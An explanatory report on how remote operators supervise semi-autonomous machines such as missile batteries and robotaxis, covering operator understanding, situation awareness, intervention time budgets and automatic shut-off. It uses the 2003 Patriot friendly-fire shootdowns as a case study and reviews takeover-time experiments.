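# Operator understanding, remote monitoring and automatic shut-off in semi-autonomous systems

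## What an operator at a distance needs in order to supervise a machine

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that performs some functions by itself while a person remains responsible for supervising it, approving its actions or taking over. Examples include air-defence missile batteries, robotaxis, drones and pavement delivery robots. The operator is the person who starts, supervises, advises or stops the system during use. In many deployments the operator is far away and sees the machine's surroundings only through cameras, sensors and status data. This arrangement is meant to combine the machine's faster reactions with the person's better understanding of situations that no programmer planned for. It works only if the operator can step in soon enough and if stepping in makes things better.

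Different fields use the word "semi-autonomous" differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that, in US military terms, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon that selects targets itself while a person watches and can intervene is called an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Both fit the broader definition above, as does a private car that steers and controls its own speed while the driver keeps watch.

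People supervise semi-autonomous machines in three main ways, which differ in what it means when the operator does nothing. If the operator must approve each action (a human "in the loop"), the machine waits until they do. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, describes robotic sentry guns that detect a target and then pass control to a command centre, where a person decides whether to fire. If the operator supervises with a veto ("on the loop"), the machine goes ahead unless they intervene. Under management by exception, which *Attune* (2026) describes as an alternative to continuous monitoring for remote robots, the operator may see nothing until an alert arrives, so no one can infer anything from their inaction before then.

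The same hardware can run under more than one of these arrangements. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as a weapon with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that a person makes the final decision on each target. Just Security takes this as evidence that a weapon's autonomy depends on the user's choice as well as on the engineering. A specification sheet therefore can't establish the operator's actual role.

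### Three conditions

Supervision from a distance works when three conditions hold. First, the operator understands what the system will do and what its actions cause. Second, the operator has a remote picture of the surroundings that is good enough to intervene, not just to watch. Third, the system deactivates automatically, which means it stops, shuts down, disables or destroys itself without a command when it malfunctions or operates outside its planned use. Planned use covers the places, conditions, times and tasks for which its makers designed it and the authorities approved it.

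Some of this already appears in official rules. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Status feedback describes only the machine, however, so an operator can see that the weapon is working properly and still not know whether a school stands next to the target.

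Engineers who write requirements for robots also treat these conditions separately. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers into six categories. One category covers information that keeps people aware of the system's state, another covers the power to direct the robot, and a third covers protective measures such as a safe mode after a failure. A system can therefore satisfy one condition completely and miss the others, for example by sending the operator flawless telemetry but providing no way to stop the machine. The taxonomy is not evidence that robots that meet the requirements cause fewer accidents.

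### What an operator has to understand

According to Boulanin and colleagues, users must know enough about a system to predict how it will operate and what foreseeable consequences will follow in the particular circumstances, but they need not know its inner workings in depth. This requires four pieces of knowledge.

The operator must know what the system will do next. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) names three properties that an interface has to support: predictability, observability (the operator can follow the system's status) and directability (the operator can influence it). Unpredictable automation has a long history in aviation. Engineers call it "automation surprise" when a system does something its user did not expect, and Boulanin and colleagues note that airline pilots commonly ask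 "what is it doing?" about their own cockpit.

The operator must also know how the system tends to fail. John Hawley, a US Army specialist whose work Boulanin and colleagues draw on, wants training to cover the machine's limits and the unusual cases at the edge of its abilities. He also wants it to let operators learn by experience when to trust the machine and when to check it more closely. He calls an operator without such training "a warm body at the system's control station".

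The operator also needs to know what the machine's action will do to people and objects nearby. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a study of the law and practice of targeting, treats knowledge of a weapon's functions and effects as incomplete until the operator combines it with knowledge of the situation on the ground, including what else is in the target area. For example, an operator could understand the guidance software completely and still not know that a bus has stopped beside the target.

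Lastly, the operator must know what happens if he or she does nothing, and what happens if he or she presses stop. Both outcomes depend on the supervision arrangement, the machine's speed and where the machine would come to rest, so they often aren't obvious. They are easy to leave out of a training course because they look obvious.

An operator holds all of this in a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, when it errs and what its actions cause. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) shows operators forming such models. Participants supervised a robot that explored an area by itself, intervened when they saw fit, and explained their decisions afterwards. One novice admitted that the robot had stood still for some time and that they could have intervened earlier. An experienced participant deliberately gave the robot time to explore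 and intervened when it navigated inefficiently. A participant of intermediate skill had made it a rule to wait 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. This rule combines a simple theory of how the robot fails with an estimate of the consequences of waiting. It is sensible for a robot stuck against a wall, where waiting only loses time, but would be dangerous for a moving car.

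Mental models also go out of date. Puscas points out that a system built on machine learning may change its behaviour over time, so the operator has to know the likely changes as well as the current behaviour. Many operators never receive a good model at all. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) argue in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* that drivers of partly automated cars bear legal and moral responsibility for a system without the stable information, training and control they would need to manage its risks. They cite interviews with 26 safety drivers, the people who sit in test vehicles to correct them, who coped with erratic software by braking early, taking over early and trading tips with colleagues. These drivers built workable mental models through experience and word of mouth, but their skill at compensating for the software can hide its faults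 from the manufacturer and the regulator.

### Situation awareness, and what watching does to it

Understanding a machine is of little use to an operator who does not know what is happening around it. The standard term for this knowledge of the surroundings is situation awareness. In the standard account, from 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings (Level 1), comprehending what they mean (Level 2), and projecting what they will do in the near future (Level 3). Puscas illustrates the levels with a tactical commander, who perceives the location and type of enemy aircraft, understands how their presence affects the mission, and foresees where they will attack.

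The remote operator of a robotaxi, for example, sees orange cones on the screen (Level 1), realises that firefighters have closed the lane (Level 2), and foresees that the car will stop where the next fire engine needs to pass (Level 3). Each level depends on the one below it. If the camera points the wrong way, or the cones are in a part of the image too blurred to read, even an experienced operator cannot reach the higher levels. A driver in the seat can lean forward, open a window or hear a siren, but a remote operator has only what the sensors and the interface deliver.

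An operator can have good information about a machine and still fail to use it when making a judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Simply distrusting machines does not solve the problem, because people who have experienced many false alarms tend to ignore a true one. Operators need calibrated trust, which is trust in proportion to what the system can do.

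Over-trust is hard to tell from under-trust, even in hindsight. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the crew took for a fighter jet. Puscas attributes the error partly to a poor display, which gave controllers the impression that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and partly to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system. Boulanin and colleagues cite the same shootdown as a famous case of under-trust, in which operators disregard relevant information from the system. Both accounts may be right about different moments in the same few minutes, since a crew can believe a wrong label and also overlook a correct reading. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat "too much trust" as a complete explanation of any error.

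Operators also lose awareness while they monitor automation. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a study of warning vibrations for drivers of automated cars, lists Endsley's reasons for this: poor vigilance and over-reliance, limited information about the system or its surroundings, and low mental engagement in people who no longer drive. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and to be able to take over when they must. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. Researchers call this drawback the "lumberjack effect", since taller trees fall harder. Boulanin and colleagues give as an example the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot abruptly returned control to the pilots.

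A good safety record provides little evidence of whether the human backup works, because an operator who goes months without a failure gets no practice at handling one.

To keep operators engaged, British defence researchers suggest giving them something to look for, such as a defined object or an anomaly, because people stay more alert when searching than when just watching. Touch cues may also help. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervised ground and aerial vehicles through hazards with visual cues, touch cues or both. Touch cues, alone or with visual cues, raised situation awareness more than visual cues alone, without increasing workload. However, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, so the scores don't show whether they spotted hazards in time.

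Another approach is to add people. The roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for the number of humans a team of unmanned vehicles needs, which Boulanin and colleagues reproduce:

humans = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

By this formula, one drone with one camera needs three people, and ten such drones need twenty-one. Anduril, by contrast, advertises teams of drones under a single operator. The formula dates from around 2010, and better software has surely taken over some of the work since then, but the automation conundrum gives a reason to doubt that greater reliability alone can reduce the number of people from twenty-one to one.

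### The time budget

All of this costs time, and the time available is finite. The time budget is the period between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which an intervention can prevent harm. Supervision can prevent the harm only if every step fits inside the time that remains before it happens:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + link delay + machine stopping time < time to harm

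The first three terms roughly match Endsley's levels, with a choice added at the end. Link delay, or latency, is the time between an event at the machine and its appearance on the operator's screen, plus the time before a command takes effect.

The time a remote operator takes to respond can account for most of a car's stopping distance. In an example with assumed figures, a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and covers about 4 metres during a total link delay of 0.3 seconds. The operator, who was attending to something else, takes 7 seconds to get oriented and decide, while the car travels about another 97 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared adds roughly 16 metres, for a total of about 117 metres. If a pedestrian steps into the road 40 metres ahead, the car would reach them in less than three seconds, before the operator could respond.

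Halving the network delay would save only 2 metres. Lowering the speed helps much more, because at 10 km/h the car covers only about 20 metres in the same 7.3 seconds before braking. An earlier warning also helps if something detects the trouble early. Limits on planned use, such as a speed cap or a closed site, therefore give the operator thinking time that no interface can provide.

Laboratory studies of takeover test how drivers use a set amount of warning time. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants worked on a distracting task in an automated car until an audible and visual request told them to take over, 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself. A countdown showed the time left. This makes the task easier, because the countdown removes almost all the time needed to notice the problem. There is no countdown for a hazard that the software has missed,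 and both takeover times and delays vary in real operations, as measured in experiments on remote viewing.

The consequences of a failed test depend on how the machine is supervised. A slow operator usually causes only delay if the machine waits for approval, but has in effect consented if it acts unless somebody objects. Air defence is harder because waiting can also kill. Boulanin and colleagues observe that militaries typically let weapons engage targets autonomously when the interval between identification and firing is too short for people, as with incoming missiles. That same short interval makes a veto unlikely to arrive in time. The operator can still restrict beforehand where, when, for how long and against what kinds of target the system may fire, which draws on understanding rather than reflexes.

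### When the machine has to stop itself

If no person can intervene in time, the safeguard has to be built into the machine. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that in most situations a human supervisor cannot be the only safeguard, and they point to existing weapons that deactivate, cancel their mission or self-destruct in situations their programming does not allow.

Automatic deactivation needs a measurable trigger. A clock can show that the permitted time has run out, a position fix that a drone has left its area, and a missing signal that the link is dead. A camera system that misidentifies an object with high confidence may produce no such sign. Automatic deactivation therefore works best against departures from planned use that a sensor can detect, and worst against errors that the software cannot distinguish from normal operation. The operator's independent picture of the situation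 matters most for those errors, which trigger no alert.

Stopping can also cause harm. An automated vehicle that cannot safely continue is usually meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is normally a standstill. German and UN rules make this a legal duty. The reasoning, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Stopping Fails*, is that less motion means less risk of collision, and that a car whose sensor degrades in bad weather does best to stop and wait. This assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle.

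Tandon and colleagues collected incidents from news reports, city agencies, a public hearing and a court case, including some in which robotaxis stopped and obstructed traffic. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the travel lanes. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as their safety design intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, also in Austin, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in the roadway near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance until emergency workers steered it out of the way. These incidents show that stopping a car to prevent one harm may cause another, such as delaying a patient in an ambulance. They can't be used to estimate how often stops go wrong, because nobody reports the thousands that inconvenience no one.

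A machine that shuts off automatically still needs an operator. If a vehicle stops in a bad place, someone must be able to see where it is, know why it stopped and be able to move it. The problem arises earlier for an aircraft in flight, because it has nowhere to stop.

### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote operators can do much more in some services than in others, a difference that public debate tends to blur. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) separates three roles. In remote monitoring, a person watches the vehicle and its diagnostics in real time but cannot take over any part of the driving. In remote assistance, the vehicle continues to drive itself while the person supplies advice or information, for example by correcting what the software has perceived, choosing among possible paths, or setting waypoints. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes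 and accelerates over a wireless link, using cameras to see.

The time budget depends on the operator's role. A remote monitor who spots a hazard can only alert somebody else. According to Hans and Walter, a remote assistant can help only after the car has stopped by itself. The assistant's job is therefore mostly to end obstructions rather than prevent collisions, and it can be done over a slow or patchy connection. A remote driver can take over while the car is moving, for instance ahead of roadworks, so the time budget has to cover every delay, including latency.

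Hans and Walter note that Waymo and Zoox, two robotaxi companies, chose remote assistance, apparently because it fits into an existing driving system and requires less of the hardware and software. They regard it as "more of a last resort". Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving, so that judgment should be treated with some caution, though his affiliation doesn't affect the technical point about stopping first. They acknowledge that remote driving, the method they prefer, needs a stable network, and that gaps in coverage divide the region where it can operate into separate areas. A car that enters a gap loses its remote driver and must then either drive itself or stop.

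## The Patriot missile shootdowns in Iraq in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft on their own side, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) lists the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams of the Royal Air Force and Nathan White of the US Navy. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar. Operators were on duty in both shootdowns and had the means to withhold the shot or cancel it in flight.

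### From radar track to launch

Two operators run a Patriot battery from a control station in a van. The battery's radar scans the sky, and its software sorts each moving object, or "track", into a category such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar emissions). The sorting criteria include the object's flight profile, its point of origin and whether it follows the rules for that airspace (Bode and Watts, 2021, *Meaning-less Human Control*). The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen and never see the aircraft itself, so they have to rely on indirect evidence to tell whether the category is wrong.

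Part of that evidence comes from a radio check known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The battery sends a challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft over Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted code, Mode 4, also existed. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is harder to interpret because the target may be an enemy aircraft, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

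The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must authorise each launch (in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto launches (on the loop). Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an account of more than 35 years of work on the system, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles from the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept warheads at the edge of space, where there is little to confuse with them, but the Patriot works in lower, crowded air. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode at all. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to take part in each step.

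Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-none, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement under way. One remaining control is the status of the launchers, which can't fire while on standby, whatever the software recommends.

### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft. A British board of inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The board's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

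The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had checked the transponder before engine start and found no fault. The battery had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes, but they would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole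 transponder.

The software already counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew probably took the lack of a reply as further confirmation, and so weighed the same evidence twice.

The crew had little other information because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working transponder.

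The sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The board says about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army handled human factors in the system, says less than 10 seconds. They may be measuring from different moments, but the difference matters because a crew could make a second check in a minute but would barely have time for one in ten seconds.

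The battery's operating mode is also in some doubt. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and an operator approved the launch. Bode and Watts write more generally that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in both Gulf wars. The British account, in which the crew decided whether to engage and then launched, fits Scharre's version better. If he is right, human approval was required but did not prevent the shootdown. Bode and Watts note that the person who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

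US Central Command's public explanation was narrower than the British board's. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's software, rules, training, isolation and IFF procedures.

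### The F/A-18 and the F-16

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. This precaution contributed to the next accident, on 2 April.

In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure. The missile then switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's nearby F/A-18.

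The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for a missile and notified the command centre, which also recorded the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

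Hawley says the director misunderstood his own weapon, while Central Command says the staff misjudged what was in the air and fired deliberately. Scharre largely follows Hawley but adds that it is still unknown why the missile struck the F/A-18. In both accounts, the communication links worked but did not prevent the shootdown. If interference caused the track, other units' reports of a missile may not have been independent confirmation.

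An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not cancelled the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The F-16 incident happened on 24 March, between the two shootdowns. A Patriot radar locked on to the jet about 30 miles south of Najaf, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to Central Command's first statement, reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, an expert said the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. None of these accounts says how the software classified the F-16, how much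 time the Patriot crew had or what the result of any IFF check was. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, which would mean nobody was there to veto a launch. The claim is thinly sourced, and no official account cited here supports it.

By then, pilots trusted the Patriot less than its crews did. When Patriot radars locked on to them, allied aircrews manoeuvred hard and radioed for someone to make the battery break its lock, according to a history of the air campaign quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

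### Faults that crews did not learn about

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

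They found that the Army had known about the problem. Operational tests before the war had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach operator training, tactics or standing procedures. Hawley writes that everyone assumed the operators would compensate for the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Users still believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

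Training made this worse. After the Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army shortened training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. It taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An Army board criticised "rote drills" and judged the Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. Vane worried about an "absolute trust in automation", a form of automation bias. Hawley argues that the crews acquired this bias in training, so he is reluctant to blame them for it.

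Hawley has a personal stake in this argument because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports with some satisfaction that a member of the investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything. But the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee with its own task force on the Patriot, came to a similar view. It identified three shortfalls: Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky, and the Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to conditions in Iraq. Training exercises had repeatedly exposed the IFF problem, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

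*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) recommends teaching operators how reliable a system is, what causes its errors and which situations bring them out, so that they trust it only as far as its reliability warrants. It draws on experiments in which people coped with imperfect automation if they had been told beforehand where and why it failed. A Patriot crew might have been taught, for example, that a friendly jet descending towards the battery with a dead transponder can look like an anti-radiation missile, but that a jet will soon change its path. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, with little on false alarms.

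By the same report's estimates, an American officer could qualify to control Patriot engagements in about eight months and an enlisted operator in about nine. An Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months of training and unit experience, and an American en-route air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months. Other organisations evidently considered such jobs harder than the US Army did, but the report gives no accident rates for the Israeli crews, so the comparison doesn't show that longer training prevents shootdowns.

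### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

Some of what the crews needed to know was arithmetic. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during 30 days of war, and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection. Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when friendly aircraft outnumber real targets by more than 4,000 to one. If the software detects every real missile, then

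share of alarms that are real = real missiles ÷ (real missiles + friendly flights × error rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. When an operator saw a missile symbol, there would be about a 69 per cent chance that the missile was real, even though the software identifies 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly. At one error in 1,000 flights, there would be 41 false missiles, and only 18 per cent of the alarms would be real.

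There were actually more chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, because about 60 Patriot units were operating and several could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. At an error rate of one in 10,000, one million observations would produce 100 false missile alarms, and only about one alarm in twelve would be real. This estimate is rough because repeated observations of the same jet are not independent.

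American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and two (18 per cent) destroyed friendly aircraft. None of the nine real targets was an anti-radiation missile, so the only engagement of that type was the false one, against the Tornado. A Patriot crew that knew how rare such missiles were in this war would have had good reason to doubt the symbol. But an operator can't identify a false alarm from base rates alone, and a crew that dismissed every alarm would have let nine ballistic missiles through.

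### Would better understanding have prevented the deaths?

A working transponder would have been the surest protection for the Tornado. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. But Mode 4 had often failed in exercises, so a crew that knew this would have expected some friendly aircraft not to reply. That knowledge could in principle have made up for the broken equipment by stopping the crew from treating the lack of a reply as proof that the aircraft was not friendly.

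Whether understanding the software could have helped the crew prevent the shootdown depends on how much time they had. The board believed that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew that knew this could have waited for part of a minute if they had one, but the knowledge would have been of little use with less than 10 seconds. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile might have killed them. The Patriot has also failed to defend against real attacks. Ding (2024) cites the official investigation of a software problem that led to the system's failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991.

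Isolation from headquarters explains much of the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew lacked wider information that might have corrected their mistake. It explains almost nothing about the F/A-18 shootdown, in which units in contact with each other built up a shared mistake. A data link helps when someone else on it has better information, but otherwise it can spread an error faster.

The F/A-18 shootdown is the best evidence for the claim about understanding if Hawley's account is right. The director would not have given that order knowing that "ready" meant "fire" for launchers in automatic mode. If Central Command's account is right, the staff intended to launch, so that knowledge would have changed nothing. They would have needed a way to tell the track from a real missile. A failed transponder is not the explanation in either account.

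Scharre treats the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when many parts of a complex system interact quickly. He counts three separate failures in the Tornado shootdown (target identification, IFF and the human check) and argues that any one or two would have been manageable. He seems right about their combined effect but a little too forgiving of the individual failures, since tests and exercises had revealed both the classification errors and the poor IFF. The human check was also less separate than he suggests, because the operator relied on target identification and IFF.

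If Hawley's account is right, better operator understanding would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. It might also have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Some other remedies would have demanded less of the crew. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would have protected the Tornado however tired or inexperienced the operators were. If the batteries had been kept in semi-automatic mode, "ready" would have meant what the director thought it meant. Automatic shut-off played no part in either case because nothing registered as a malfunction.

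### What changed afterwards

The most drastic change came during the war. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the specific shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request, so the rule effectively put the Patriot out of use. No more Iraqi missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

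The senior British commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. These measures protect an aircraft without relying on the missile crew's skill. The US Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over engagements.

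The Army changed its training too. Instructors now included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the software's classifications, but the courses did not become much longer. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct many of the problems, along with a new coordination centre that gave commanders a fuller picture. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. The test crews had not met their training objectives, so it is unclear how properly trained crews would have done. The Army's evaluators nevertheless concluded that training to the existing standard would not adequately prepare operators for the new software.

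Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had since corrected the problems behind the shootdowns. Hawley disagreed a year later, saying that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley took part in this testing, so his judgment is better informed.

More recent cases suggest that the difficulty is not limited to the Patriot. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea, a week after its strike group arrived and hours after the group first attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some systemic, and describes how an unexpectedly early volley of drones and missiles added to the crew's stress.

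Bode and Watts compare the Patriot with other air-defence systems and find similar circumstances in Iran's shootdown of a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, which killed 176 people. Iran said that commanders had warned the crew of incoming cruise missiles, and that the operator could not get through to ask for authorisation and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts argue that talk of "human error" in such cases distracts from how automation limits what the operator can know and do, and that good training does not remove those limits.

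The same material also includes a case in which judgment prevailed. When USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, another American warship, USS Sides, was receiving the same radar data through a data link. Its captain did not authorise a shot, because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The Sides was not in the gun battle that occupied the Vincennes, and it did not carry the Aegis combat system, so the comparison can't show that the captain's understanding made the difference.

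## Experiments on remote viewing and taking over

People need time to make sense of an unfamiliar scene, so it matters whether the Patriot crew had ten seconds or a minute before firing on the Tornado. Researchers have measured that time mostly with cars. They have also tested how remote drivers are affected by delay, compressed video and different camera positions. The participants are mostly students, usually driving on simulated roads. Such experiments are useful for showing that one condition is worse than another, but much less so for predicting how a paid operator will perform on an ordinary shift.

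### How long it takes to understand a traffic scene

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 licensed drivers 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane. Each clip lasted 1 to 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own car.

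Participants worked out the lanes first, with no further improvement after 3 seconds. Their counts of the cars stopped improving significantly at about 7 seconds, and their judgments of the cars' positions at about 12. Judgments of relative speed were still improving between the 12-second and 20-second clips, and the experiment can't show when they would level off because no clip was longer than 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to infer speed from changes in the scene, so they must find a car before they can follow it. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation. Participants at first divided their attention about equally between the mirrors and the road ahead, and later looked mostly at the road.

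An operator deciding whether to step in probably most needs to know relative speed, because it shows which gaps are closing. Relative speed also takes the longest to judge.

The participants were poor judges of their own performance. Those who said that the task was hard or the time too short did not necessarily place the cars less accurately. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over, and 12 seconds was generally enough for them. Judging by the main experiment, their sense of the other cars' speeds would still have been improving at that point. The pilot was too small to settle much, but it is a reason not to treat an operator's claim to be ready as proof of readiness.

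*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* applies these times to people who supervise vehicles remotely. It notes that, under British guidelines, a remote operator should match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car. Applying the times this way seems reasonable, since the participants looked at a flat screen and felt no motion. Their task was easier than a real operator's in some ways, because they knew what the researchers would ask, had nothing else to do, and saw cars that never changed lane or speed. But they had to reconstruct every car, including those behind that a driver could often ignore. The range of 7 to 20 seconds is therefore a rough guide, and real scenes could take more or less time.

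Latent hazards, dangers that have not yet appeared, are harder to notice. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared people who drove throughout with people who took over from the automation 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before such a hazard. Lu and colleagues report that drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a latent pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had driven throughout. A Dutch simulator study, SWOV's *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, found a similar pattern among participants who played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. On average, they looked at 29 per cent of the latent hazards with 4 seconds' warning and 47 per cent with 6 seconds.

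### Drivers act before they understand

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is wrong. The 26 participants either read a newspaper or monitored the system in a simulated car, which prompted them to take over at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Newspaper readers were slower and varied more. The driver who took 25.7 seconds presumably chose to wait for part of that time, since the delay posed no danger.

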